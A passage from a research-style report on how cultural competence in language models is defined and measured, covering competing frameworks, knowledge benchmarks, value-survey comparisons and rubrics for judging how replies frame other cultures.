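- Culturally responsive practice adaptation: changing assessments, plans or schedules to fit a client's values.
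- Power-conscious engagement: sharing decisions with clients and respecting their expertise.

Most of these subskills seem to be written for human professionals such as social workers. One includes adjusting eye contact, which a text chatbot cannot do. Fang and colleagues tell annotators to count only observable outputs, but they kept the professional wording in the cultural subskills. They define moral judgement, by contrast, as something "the model" does. The list does include self-reflexivity, which the three-level definition omits.

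Fang and colleagues used the map to classify research papers, not to score models. Of 15,934 papers on language models, 95 studied cultural competence directly. All of these involved cultural knowledge, and about 60 involved adaptive communication. To check the labelling, two cognitive scientists independently assigned domains to 50 papers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is decent agreement overall, but it is almost no evidence that cultural competence was labelled reliably, because the 50 papers came from a pool of 31,505 and may have included none on culture unless the sampling favoured them.

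### A language scale applied to Claude

The Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR), a US government body, maintains a scale from 0 to 5 for rating people's command of a language. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026), who spent 12 years in language testing at a US military language school, applied the scale to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Baluta wrote 12 prompts and gave each to Claude three times in each of six languages (English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German), which produced 216 replies. A prompt's complexity level is the ILR level a person would need to understand it and respond well, and a reply's adequacy level is the level a person would need to have written it.

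The study's central question is whether the adequacy level for the same prompt varies between languages. Baluta gives average lengths (266 words in French, 205 in German) and similarity scores, but no adequacy levels by language, so the question remains unanswered.

The more useful findings come from Baluta's own reading of the replies. When asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died, Claude did not mention the Orthodox mourning traditions of parastas, pomană or coliva. Baluta found the advice correct but so generic that it would have suited any Western European, a fault that a check for factual errors would have missed.

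The scale is a doubtful tool for finding such gaps, since a model could write advice in sophisticated Romanian and still leave out the parastas. The Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR) cautions that language proficiency and cultural knowledge do not always align, and it has a separate scale, *Skill Level Descriptions for Competence in Intercultural Communication*, which Baluta did not use. Baluta was also the only rater, although official ILR ratings typically need two. A second rater might have caught a contradiction about one ambiguous prompt. The results section describes the Spanish replies as adopting one interpretation without comment, while the discussion describes them as asking for clarification.

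### One question about table manners

Suppose a user asks, "Is it polite to leave food on my plate?" and adds nothing else. Dev and colleagues use almost the same question as an example. They want the reply to reflect local etiquette: leaving food signals abundance in China, but may signal waste or dislike in the United States or Japan. A model might plausibly reply in any of three ways:

- Flat answer: no, because it suggests that you didn't enjoy the meal.
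- List: it depends, since a Chinese host may take it as a sign of plenty and an American or Japanese host as waste.
- Question: where are you eating, and who is the host?

None of the schemes comes with a scoring guide for this case, so the marks below apply their definitions as literally as possible.

| Scheme | Flat answer | List | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels: awareness | No named culture to check | Pass, if the facts are right | Nothing to score |
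| Three levels: sensitivity | Fail: one custom presented as normal | Pass | Very little to score |
| Three levels: competence | Nothing to score yet | Nothing to score yet | Nothing to score yet |
| Google: sensing | Unclear | Pass | Pass |
| Google: scoping | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Google: fluency | Fail | Pass | Nothing to score yet |
| Fang and colleagues | Weak on cultural knowledge | Better, but treats each country as uniform | Perhaps some credit for self-reflexivity |
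| Baluta | Probably a low adequacy level | Probably a higher one | Depends on how the rater views asking |

Evaluators need a second turn to test competence. If the user adds that the dinner is at their partner's grandparents' house in Chengdu, evaluators can see whether the model revises its flat answer or, if it asked a question, uses the reply.

The flat answer is hard to diagnose under the Google framework. The model may not have detected that manners vary, or it may have detected this and defaulted to an American dinner. These faults need different fixes, and Dev and colleagues say a main benefit of their approach is finding the specific weakness. To distinguish the two faults, evaluators would need a further probe, such as asking the model whether the answer depends on the country.

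Asking which country is meant is part of meta-cultural competence. A model gets credit for it under the Google framework but practically none under the three levels. Dev and colleagues are a little inconsistent about when a model should ask. For a question about disagreeing with one's boss, they want the model to ask for context, but for the plate they want the local customs. Baluta found that Claude asked for clarification of an ambiguous message in all three German runs, and attributed this to German norms of precision. On that reading, asking is a feature of a language rather than a skill that a model should show in every language.

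A reply that lists answers for several countries can still be biased in its choice of countries. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in 12 languages without naming a place. In the eleven languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, although it matched only 26% of the local answers in the data. Models often gave the right local answer and added the American one. For instance, a user who asked in Korean for their international phone code got the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Training models to follow instructions made the lists longer and the American answers more common. An evaluator who gave a mark for every country named would reward models for adding these answers.

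Other behaviours also get credit under only one scheme. Only sensing covers knowing when to leave culture out, so if a user from Japan asked for gold's chemical symbol and the model talked about Japanese attitudes to gold, it would lose nothing on the three levels. A list describing the American custom as "more modern" would fail on sensitivity but might pass every sample indicator in the Google framework. That framework includes earlier conversation as a cue for scoping, but none of its sample indicators tests whether a model drops a wrong assumption once the user corrects it. Only Baluta's design would show whether a Romanian speaker gets worse advice than an English speaker about the same dinner.

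### What a definition has to state

The gaps between these schemes suggest seven things that evaluators need from a definition before they can use it.

*Model or whole system.* A model can use the location of a user's connection only if the surrounding software passes it on, so a chatbot may fail at scoping because the model never received that information. Dev and colleagues count such data among the cues but don't separate failures of the model from failures of the software. Baluta is much clearer, specifying that the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so they may not hold for an app that gives the same model instructions and a user profile.

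A definition must specify behaviour that scorers can identify in a reply, such as naming customs from two countries. Scorers can't check for "power-conscious engagement" until someone describes what it looks like in text.

*Eliciting condition.* The models Miao and colleagues tested looked far better at adapting when the prompt told them to infer the user's background first. A claim that a model adapts to its users has to specify whether the prompt included that instruction.

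A test can also classify a model's errors, which makes a low score more useful by suggesting the reason for it. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a test about the Igbo people of Nigeria, gives each multiple-choice question three wrong answers drawn from four types: Western assumptions, shallow description, customs of the Yoruba or Hausa (two other Nigerian peoples), and stereotypes about Africa as a whole. A model that keeps choosing Yoruba customs probably needs different training data from one that keeps choosing Western assumptions, such as that everyone lives in a nuclear family.

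The definition should identify the populations involved: the users, the people whose customs count as correct, and the raters. Naming only a language is too broad. Mor-Lan and colleagues collected Spanish answers for 20 countries and found that models gave too much weight to Mexico and Argentina and too little to Honduras and Bolivia. A model could therefore score well in Spanish overall and still serve Hondurans poorly.

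A definition should specify how its parts are ordered, or state that they have no order. The Interagency Language Roundtable's *Language Skill Level Descriptions* state that, for speaking, each base level implies control of the ones below it, so an examiner who awards a 3 is also vouching for level 2. Nejadgholi and colleagues number their levels but don't say whether a model has to pass one to qualify for the next. Sensing, scoping and fluency have a different kind of order, as steps in handling a single request. Fang and colleagues derive their layers from how human abilities develop and support each other, and call the dependencies between layers hypotheses that they have not validated.

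A definition should come with evidence that raters can apply it consistently, so that two people who read the same reply usually give it the same mark. None of the four schemes has this evidence, and it would be among the easier gaps to fill.

| Requirement | Nejadgholi and colleagues | Dev and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Baluta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or whole system | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
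| Behaviour | Yes | Yes, through sample indicators | Partly: professional wording | Partly: writing level clearer than cultural fit |
| Eliciting condition | Yes | Partly: sample probes | No | Yes |
| Failure signs | Yes | Partly: examples such as Western defaults | No | Partly: English habits carried into other languages |
| Population | No | Partly: calls for diverse raters | No | Partly: languages, not communities |
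| Rule for ordering | Partly: numbered levels | Partly: steps and rising complexity | Partly: untested layers | Taken from the human scale, untested on models |
| Proof that raters can apply it | No | No | Only for classifying papers | No: one rater |

Some of the "no" entries are more serious than others. Fang and colleagues set out to map research, so they had little need to specify eliciting conditions, and Dev and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of population to whoever builds the test. An evaluator who uses either scheme has to supply what is missing.

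A full definition for the question about the plate could still be quite short. Suppose a travel company wants to test scoping in its chatbot. An English-speaking customer asks one question about etiquette without naming a place, and location data is switched off. The chatbot passes if it either asks where the customer will be or gives customs that differ between countries, and it fails if it presents one country's custom as universal. Residents of the company's ten most popular destinations decide which customs are accurate. A pass would not be evidence of any other capability. Before the main test, two raters independently score the same 100 replies and rewrite the guidelines if they disagree on more than ten. The company might reasonably prefer other numbers, but a customer or critic could see exactly what the chatbot had to do to pass.

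## Evidence from closed questions: knowledge tests and value surveys

A closed question restricts a model to a short answer, such as a letter, a date or a number from 1 to 10. Evaluators can easily ask thousands of these questions and score the answers automatically. They use closed questions in knowledge tests, where each question has a right answer, and in value surveys, where no answer is right or wrong. Knowledge tests can give direct evidence of cultural awareness, but it is much less clear what capability, if any, value surveys measure.

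### How a knowledge test works

To build a knowledge test, researchers choose cultures and topics, collect facts about them, turn the facts into questions and have people who know the culture check the result. The apology from Japan might look like this as a made-up test item:

*An employee of a large Tokyo firm is writing to apologise to the head of another department, whom they barely know. Which phrase fits best?*

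- A. *Gomen ne*
- B. *Mōshiwake gozaimasen*
- C. *Otsukaresama desu*
- D. *Warui, warui*

The right answer is B, a formal apology. Friends might use A or D, and C is a greeting between colleagues. A computer can score the item by comparing one letter with the key, so nobody has to judge the model's tone. But the item makes the task much easier by stating the size of the firm, the difference in rank and how well the two people know each other. The user in the original request mentioned none of these.

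Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60%. The true share is even lower if some wrong options are easy to rule out, as option C probably is here.

Short written answers are harder to guess, but also harder to score. An LLM judge usually compares the reply with a recorded answer, and its marks can vary. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) studied the judge for SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of general factual knowledge, by having it mark the same replies ten times. The judge was inconsistent about approximate numbers, such as a reply of 180 where the recorded answer was 200, so *SimpleQA Verified* gives each number a range of acceptable values. A question about the usual size of a wedding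 gift would also need a range, which local people would have to supply.

Test makers also have to decide how to score a model that admits it doesn't know. SimpleQA marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and reports the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right, the two shares are 45% and 75%, and the score is about 56%. CulturALL counts only correct answers, so the same model would score 45% there, and guessing at the other 40 questions could raise its score but not lower it. Nejadgholi and colleagues list inventing customs among the signs that a model fails at awareness, so SimpleQA's rule seems better for a cultural test.

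### The main benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later work. BLEnD covers everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions. CulturalBench covers 45 countries, with questions that people wrote and other people checked. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in many languages. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) summarise this work in *Whose Facts Count?* and note that models did better on BLEnD for cultures with a larger presence online. Lin and colleagues consider BLEnD and INCLUDE too close to encyclopaedic trivia to show how a model would handle everyday tasks.

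Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CultureScope*, tried to make the coverage more systematic. They divided culture into 140 dimensions in three layers: common norms such as festivals, everyday habits, and underlying values and social structures. They turned each dimension into a web search, such as one for festivals in Spanish culture, and had GPT-4o filter and summarise the results. A language model then used the summaries to write questions about facts, the meaning of customs, misleading claims, and combinations of several facts. The benchmark covers Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, with about 11,000 questions on each culture in English and a similar number in the local language.

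This method could be extended to other cultures with little effort, but it depends heavily on the web pages. Two annotators for each culture checked a sample and approved at least 97% of it. But for the questions, they checked whether the question, answer and source summary agreed with one another, which would not reveal that a tourism site had described a custom from an outsider's perspective. The label "Spanish culture" is also very broad. Mor-Lan and colleagues needed separate answers for 20 Spanish-speaking countries, even for simple local facts.

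CulturALL bases its 2,610 questions on everyday problems. Each question comes with a short scenario, and together they cover 14 languages, 51 regions and 16 topics. One question, in Chinese, is about flowers in late August. To answer it, a model has to work out which festival is approaching, recall its customs and know what different flowers symbolise.

Fifteen volunteers worked on the questions. They drew some from their own experience, and GPT-4o drafted others from older benchmarks and from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. The team searched Xiaohongshu in Chinese even for material on other countries. The volunteers for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese nationals who had studied those languages for eight to twenty years. They probably know a great deal, but their questions may reflect what a well-informed visitor notices. If so, the outsider's view that limits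 the three-level definition also affects this test of its first level.

Lin and colleagues set out to make the questions hard. They tested each draft question on three older models, and if at least two answered correctly, volunteers looked for ways to make it harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with a less famous hiking trail there or by joining two questions into one. The team then tested eight models from mid-2025 in 15 configurations and removed every question that all 15 got right. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and three Qwen models from Alibaba. The table shows the best configuration of several of these models. "Easy" questions are those that 10 to 14 configurations answered correctly, and "hard" ones are those that at most four did.

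| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 44.5% | 92.6% | 65.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 37.9% | 90.9% | 59.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5 | 37.6% | 91.3% | 57.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.7% | 91.5% | 56.0% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.7% | 67.2% | 33.6% | 4.7% |

The team removed the easiest questions, so the top score of 44.48% is not the share of everyday cultural problems that a model could solve in 2025. It also doesn't show how newer models would perform. GPT-4o, which is older than any model in the table, scored 87.5% on CultureScope's English questions about Spanish-speaking cultures. The two results are hard to compare with each other. They are more useful for comparing models on the same questions, and neither shows how much models know about culture in general.

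Comparisons between regions need more care, because the samples are small. If the 2,610 questions were a random sample, a score of 44.48% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. But each region has only about 51 questions on average, which raises the margin to nearly 14 points, so a six-point gain for one country would be weak evidence of improvement.

Web search added 6.6 points to Gemini's score and almost nothing to the Qwen models' scores. A school that bought Gemini without search would get the system that scored 37.9%, so the claim has to include the configuration the evaluators tested.

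### The effect of the question's language

When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their questions into English, their best configuration's score fell from 44.48% to 36.40%. They suggest that translation removes cultural nuance. Another possible reason is that the Korean wording indicates that the answer should fit Korea, while the English translation may not, because the writers avoided explicit hints in the scenarios. The model might then know the Korean custom but answer for the wrong country. That would be a failure of scoping, in Dev and colleagues' terms, or just an unanswerable question.

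*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse when models wrote freely: they tended to show more cultural awareness in English. Seven models wrote short texts in 13 languages on topics such as a person from China having dinner. GPT-4o-mini picked out the dishes, books, clothes and other items, and the team matched them to entries in Wikidata, a public database, to find their country of origin. In one example, the English text mentioned Peking duck, while the Arabic text had only rice and grilled meat.

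The two findings are compatible if naming the country matters. Many of Zhao and colleagues' prompts named it, so a model writing in English did not have to infer it from the language. But their measures also reward something other than correct answers. One is the share of items that come from the relevant country, so a model that mentioned Peking duck whenever it wrote about a Chinese dinner would get a full score. Another measure counts how many different items appear, which would only partly detect this repetition.

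On CultureScope, GPT-4o also seems to do better in English, at least on Spanish-speaking cultures, where it scored 87.5% in English and 76.1% in Spanish. On Chinese culture it did about equally well in English and Chinese, while the small Qwen3-8B did better in Chinese (89.3%) than in English (79.6%). However, Zhang and colleagues built the English and local-language question sets separately, so the questions may differ in difficulty as well as language. Because the results are so mixed, an evaluator can't assume that a score in one language will hold in another.

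### CQ-Bench and the meaning of a test's name

A test's name can suggest a much broader ability than the one its questions require. *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (Liu, Dey and colleagues, 2025) presents CQ-Bench as a benchmark for the metacognitive part of cultural intelligence ("CQ"), the part that concerns one's own cultural assumptions.

To make a test item, Liu and colleagues usually took five statements from international opinion surveys, such as the statement that work is a duty towards society, and assigned an attitude to each at random. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a conversation among four or five characters in a setting such as a restaurant or a national park. The characters had to hold the assigned attitudes without stating them. In one story, the belief that voters are often bribed became a remark about "rumors and tales around voting". GPT-4o checked that the attitudes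 were present and consistent.

The models had to identify the characters' attitude to a given statement, pick the story's values from a list of 15, or name the values without a list. When picking from the list, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.809 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.814, where 1 is perfect. Three people who did the same tasks on 25 stories averaged 0.768. The people did better at identifying attitudes, scoring 0.689 against 0.622 for o1 and 0.635 for R1. The models often confused a neutral attitude with agreement, or "not often" with "not at all often". Both models scored above 0.8 when Liu and colleagues merged similar options, which means that much of the shortfall came from fine distinctions on survey scales.

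CQ-Bench tests whether a model can infer the opinions of fictional people from what they say. A model that adapts to users' hints probably needs this skill. But the characters' attitudes are random and don't follow any country's pattern, so knowing a culture, such as how most people in a country feel about work, doesn't help. The tasks also never require a model to notice its own assumptions or revise a reply. A high score would therefore not establish awareness, sensitivity or competence, although it might be decent evidence for one component of competence.

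### Who decides which facts count

Even a test that measures knowledge well must draw that knowledge from some source, an issue AlKhamissi and colleagues examined in their anthropological reading of 20 benchmarks. They distinguish four ways of framing culture: as knowledge, as shared preferences, as something people do in particular situations, and as a source of bias and stereotypes. Most of the prominent benchmarks use the first two, which produce easily scored questions. The team also identified six recurring problems. The counts below come from its summary table, which has 21 rows.

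| Problem | How it arises | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Material comes from sites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people speak for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Survey scales replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Nations as cultures | One set of norms covers a country | 6 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer becomes the right one | 6 |
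| Missing context | Questions leave out the situation or history | 4 |

The counts are rough. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and don't claim they are representative. In the text, they also criticise two benchmarks, BBQ and CASA, for missing context, but they leave both unmarked in that column of the table. Several of the 20 benchmarks test for stereotypes or moral judgement, so a problem that is common on the list may be less common among knowledge tests.

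The apology item needs one correct option, and a single annotator from a traditional company might choose it for the whole of Tokyo. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording disagreement instead of removing it. The item's makers could ask 50 office workers and publish how many chose each phrase. A model that picked a minority answer would then lose fewer marks than one that picked an answer nobody gave. A question about the date of a public holiday doesn't need this.

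SimpleQA shows how much one person's choices can affect a benchmark. Zahra and colleagues audited all 4,326 of its questions in September 2026 and found 128 about Colombia, of which 117 (2.70% of the benchmark) asked when a municipality was founded. Haas and colleagues had reported the same cluster in 2025, with a count of 119. Both teams think a single rater wrote these questions. Zahra and colleagues attribute this to the rater's interest in founding dates, and Haas and colleagues to badly designed incentives for raters. A single author is very plausible but remains an inference, because OpenAI did not release the raters' identities.

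The cluster makes SimpleQA look more international than it is. The benchmark has 362 questions (8.4%) that refer to the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Without the Colombian questions, 234 remain, or 5.41%. The dates also cover very narrow knowledge. Zahra and colleagues point out that a question about the founding of Sonsón, in Antioquia, has an official answer but leaves out the place's history before it became a municipality. A model that memorised all 117 dates could raise its share of correct answers by 2.7 percentage points without learning anything about how Colombians live.

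SimpleQA was never presented as a cultural test, so its cluster of Colombian questions is mainly a warning against sorting a general benchmark by country and reporting the result as cultural knowledge. The rest of the audit is weaker. Zahra and colleagues scored the questions for cultural shortcomings on six dimensions, but on two of these their human raters agreed less than chance would predict, even after discussing their disagreements. The team also wrote 50 questions of its own, which did much better under the same scoring. That result was almost guaranteed, because the team drew these questions from oral traditions, community knowledge and contested histories. These problems don't affect the count of Colombian questions, which doesn't depend on the scoring.

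### What a high score leaves open

If a model answers every question about Japan correctly on a well-made test, its developer can fairly claim that it has cultural awareness of the facts tested, and perhaps of similar ones. But the model may have recalled the answers without knowing the customs, because published questions can end up in training data. Zahra and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that most of the question-and-answer pairs from another benchmark, CharXiv Reasoning, appeared in its training corpus. Correct answers to new questions that the evaluators keep private would be better evidence.

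Closed questions also prompt the model for the relevant fact, which most users don't do when they ask for help. The models that Miao and colleagues tested could usually name a user's country but often failed to use its units of measurement. Similarly, a model might choose *mōshiwake gozaimasen* from four options and still write a casual apology to a department head, with no effect on its test score.

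Low scores on simple, undisputed local facts are easier to interpret. If a model gets these facts wrong when the question states the country, it lacks awareness of them, however polite its replies are. A low score on a test like CulturALL doesn't support the same conclusion, because the test excludes questions that every model can answer.

### Value surveys

To find out which population a model resembles, researchers give it questions from value surveys and compare its answers with those of national samples. One such question is "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers often plot the results on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which scores a person's or country's answers on two scales. One runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation, and the other runs from traditional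 to secular values.

A 2024 study found that five GPT models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on this map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and ten questions. The ten models it could place, including the Chinese ones, all fell in the self-expression half. The general finding therefore seems fairly robust, at least for questions in English.

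The exact positions are much less robust. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question ten times in the same words, with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random part of text generation) where a model allowed it. They also asked it in 30 different ways, which combined three tones (standard, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

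NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of answers varies. The first covers the repeated answers, the second covers the answers to different prompts, and the third, σ_culture, covers the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another, so its position relative to them means little.

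For example, on the importance of God, the small Google model Gemma2-2B had a σ_seed of 1.62 and a σ_prompt of 1.52, while σ_culture was 1.90, so the ratio is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90, or 1.65. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that Nguyen and Ahmad could score (42%), and the highest value was 5.56. It was above 1 on six of ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by just 0.1.

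Despite its name, σ_culture measures the spread between the 12 models and contains no information about human cultures. The ratio therefore depends on which models the researchers included. A more varied set with twice the spread would have lowered Gemma's ratio to 0.83 with no change in Gemma's answers, while a set of very similar models would have made every ratio look much worse.

The formula is also rather strict because it adds the two kinds of noise directly. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers Gemma's ratio to 1.17 and Qwen2.5-7B's ratio on happiness from 1.26 to 0.93. Several of the 49 pairs would drop below 1. Nine of the 12 models are small (at most 8 billion parameters), and as a group they were noisier than the three commercial ones, so the 42% is not an estimate for today's leading systems. It is still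 a strong reason to measure the noise before reporting that a model is closer to Sweden than to Canada.

Nguyen and Ahmad state that the ratio checks reliability, or consistency, not validity. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave homosexuality the highest possible justifiability rating under every wording. These answers are perfectly reliable, but they might reflect a fixed default rather than a culture.

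### Comparing models with human populations

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made a more direct comparison with the differences between human populations. They gave five large models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. These trivial changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the survey data.

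They also questioned whether agreement on a few topics predicts agreement on others. When they grouped 65 countries using only one or two of six standard cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This held for both the human data and the models' answers. A model that resembles Brazil on questions about family might therefore be very different from Brazil on questions about authority.

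When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a particular country, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as different countries' human answers were from one another. Optimising the prompts with half of the human data reduced this to 1.9 times. A survey of people in a different country would have predicted opinion in Jordan better than the models did.

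The answer options in a survey can create an apparent preference. Earlier research found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. They allow that stable preferences may exist in narrow cases, but recommend that researchers register their methods in advance so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking result.

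A model may also resemble a population by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were very close together, near the middle of almost every scale, and far from the human data. A country whose people do answer near the middle will then look well represented. The study therefore adjusted its scores for the models' tendency to give similar answers for every country.

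Better language skills don't reliably bring a model's answers closer to local opinion. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the World Values Survey. In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills were also closer to local opinion. The OpenAI models and the OLMo models, from the research institute AI2, showed no consistent pattern. So a developer can't treat fluent Danish as evidence that a model reflects Danish values, and probably shouldn't expect a more fluent successor to reflect them better.

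### Why resemblance is not a level of capability

Even if researchers solved all these problems and showed that a model's answers closely matched those of people in Jordan, the model would still not have shown any of the three levels. A devout Jordanian may be very bad at explaining what most Jordanians believe about religion, while a good teacher can explain it without sharing the belief.

A close match between a model's answers and a population's might not be desirable. More of a capability is generally better, but a model can't move closer to one population without moving away from others that disagree with it. If most people in a country consider homosexuality unjustifiable, a model that agreed with them would be well aligned by this measure, but a gay user there would be unlikely to find it more competent. Comparing averages also hides disagreement within a population. If half of a population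 answers 1 and half answers 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that answers 5 will look close to a country where nobody gave that answer.

Refusals cause a similar difficulty. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1-8B gave no rating for the justifiability of homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, declined to answer how proud it was of its nationality. As a result, neither model could be placed on the map. But a language model has no nationality, so declining the question about national pride is arguably the most accurate reply.

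Evaluators can turn the same survey into a test of awareness by asking the model how respondents answered. "What share of respondents in Jordan said that God was very important in their lives?" has a right answer, which depends on the year and the sample. A model that gives the right figure could also describe the minority who answered differently. The original survey questions are still useful for finding a model's default opinions. Those opinions might affect its advice, but evaluators have to read the advice to find out.

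## Evidence from single responses judged for framing and appropriateness

Closed questions can't show how a model frames a culture, including whether it is condescending, so evaluators have to let it write a full reply and have someone judge the text. Researchers have built several tests around single replies, and developers could cite most of them as evidence of cultural sensitivity. But these tests mostly record whether the model recognized a custom or allowed for it, not how it talked about the people who follow it.

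### Scoring one reply

The prompt should raise a cultural difference without hinting at how to discuss it. "Why do so many adults in India live with their parents?" would work, because a careless writer could easily rank one culture above another while explaining the difference. Adding "please be respectful" would mostly test whether the model follows instructions. Evaluators should also ask the reverse question, such as why so many Americans move away from their parents. If the model explains the Indian habit by poverty and the American one by personal choice, comparing the replies shows a difference in framing that would be harder to see in either one alone.

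Raters then need a rubric. The one below is only an illustration. It uses four of Bennett's stages and adapts the sample phrases that Nejadgholi and colleagues give for three of them.

| Stance | Mark "yes" if the reply | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Says or implies that the difference doesn't exist | "Families are the same everywhere" |
| Defence | Ranks the cultures, in either direction | "Indians haven't yet learned to be independent" |
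| Minimisation | Admits the difference, then dismisses it as trivial | "Deep down, every family wants the same thing" |
| Acceptance | Gives reasons that people who follow the practice would recognise, and allows for variation | "Grandparents often help with the children, though many families live apart" |

A reply passes if it gets a "yes" for acceptance and a "no" for everything else. Raters also copy out the words that decided each mark, so that other people can check their reasoning. Here are two invented answers to the question about India:

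- Answer A: "Many Indians still live with their parents because housing is expensive and tradition is strong. As the country modernises and people become better educated, they are learning to stand on their own feet."
- Answer B: "In many Indian families, grandparents help to raise the children, and adult children look after their parents in old age. Sharing a home also saves money. Plenty of couples live separately, and some who share a home would rather not."

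Answer A fails because it shows defence. The phrase "learning to stand on their own feet" places Indian families at an earlier stage of a process that other people have already gone through. The remark about housing costs may be accurate, so a fact-checker could have passed the answer. Answer B passes because it gets a "yes" only for acceptance.

Real replies are often harder to score. If Answer B ended with "every family, after all, wants to look after its own", one rater might mark it as minimisation while another might see a friendly closing line. At least two raters should therefore score each reply independently, and the evaluators should report how far the raters agreed.

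The percentage of matching marks can be misleading here, because failures may be rare. Suppose two raters each mark defence in 8 of 100 replies, but only 3 of those replies are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Observed agreement (p_o) is 0.90. Chance agreement (p_e), which the raters would reach by assigning the same number of marks at random, is 0.08² + 0.92², or about 0.853. Kappa is therefore only about 0.32. The two raters have very different ideas of what counts as defence, so the rubric needs more examples before anyone uses it.

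### Recognising an offence

Nejadgholi and colleagues name two existing resources for this level, MC-SIGNS and SHADES. MC-SIGNS, from *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), covers 288 gesture-country pairs, such as crossed fingers in Vietnam, where the gesture can offend women. About five people from the country's region rated each pair as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive.

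Yerukola and colleagues used the ratings to test whether language models could classify a named gesture in a given country. They also asked the models for advice without naming a gesture, such as how people in Vietnam wish someone luck, and counted it as an error if a model suggested the American gesture in a place where it is offensive.

In the classification test, the models correctly identified between 63% and 99% of the offensive gestures but only 1% to 61% of the harmless ones. Google's small Gemma-2B labeled nearly every gesture offensive, yet it had the lowest error rate when giving advice, at 19.0%. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the best balance in classification but the highest error rate in advice, at 69.0%. These models are old and mostly small, and current ones probably do better on both tests. The reversal is still a good reason not to treat a classification score as evidence of what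 a model will do when it gives advice.

The classification test measures awareness, and the advice test measures whether the model uses that awareness. Neither measures framing. A model could correctly warn a traveller about crossed fingers but add that people there are rather touchy about such things. It would classify the gesture correctly and make no error in its advice, but it would fail the rubric for defence.

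*SHADES*, by Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025), is a collection of stereotypes from 37 regions, translated into 16 languages. Early evaluations with it found that models differ significantly in how they recognise and reflect the stereotypes. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), which reuses the collection, reports that it contains 304 stereotypes, including "Working women can't be good mothers". Each stereotype has a template into which evaluators can insert other social groups. Each is also labelled with the cultures and languages it applies to, as *RedVox* (2026) notes, so evaluators can choose stereotypes that are current where they work.

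A model that endorses these statements clearly has a problem, but a model could reject all 304 and still write Answer A, which ranks cultures in its own words. A reply that rejects a stereotype can also be badly framed. If a user asked whether some nationality is lazy and the model replied that people are the same everywhere, it would reject the stereotype but also deny cultural difference. Evaluators could make better use of SHADES for this level by posing each stereotype as a user's question and scoring the reply with a rubric like the one above.

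### Noticing a norm that nobody mentioned

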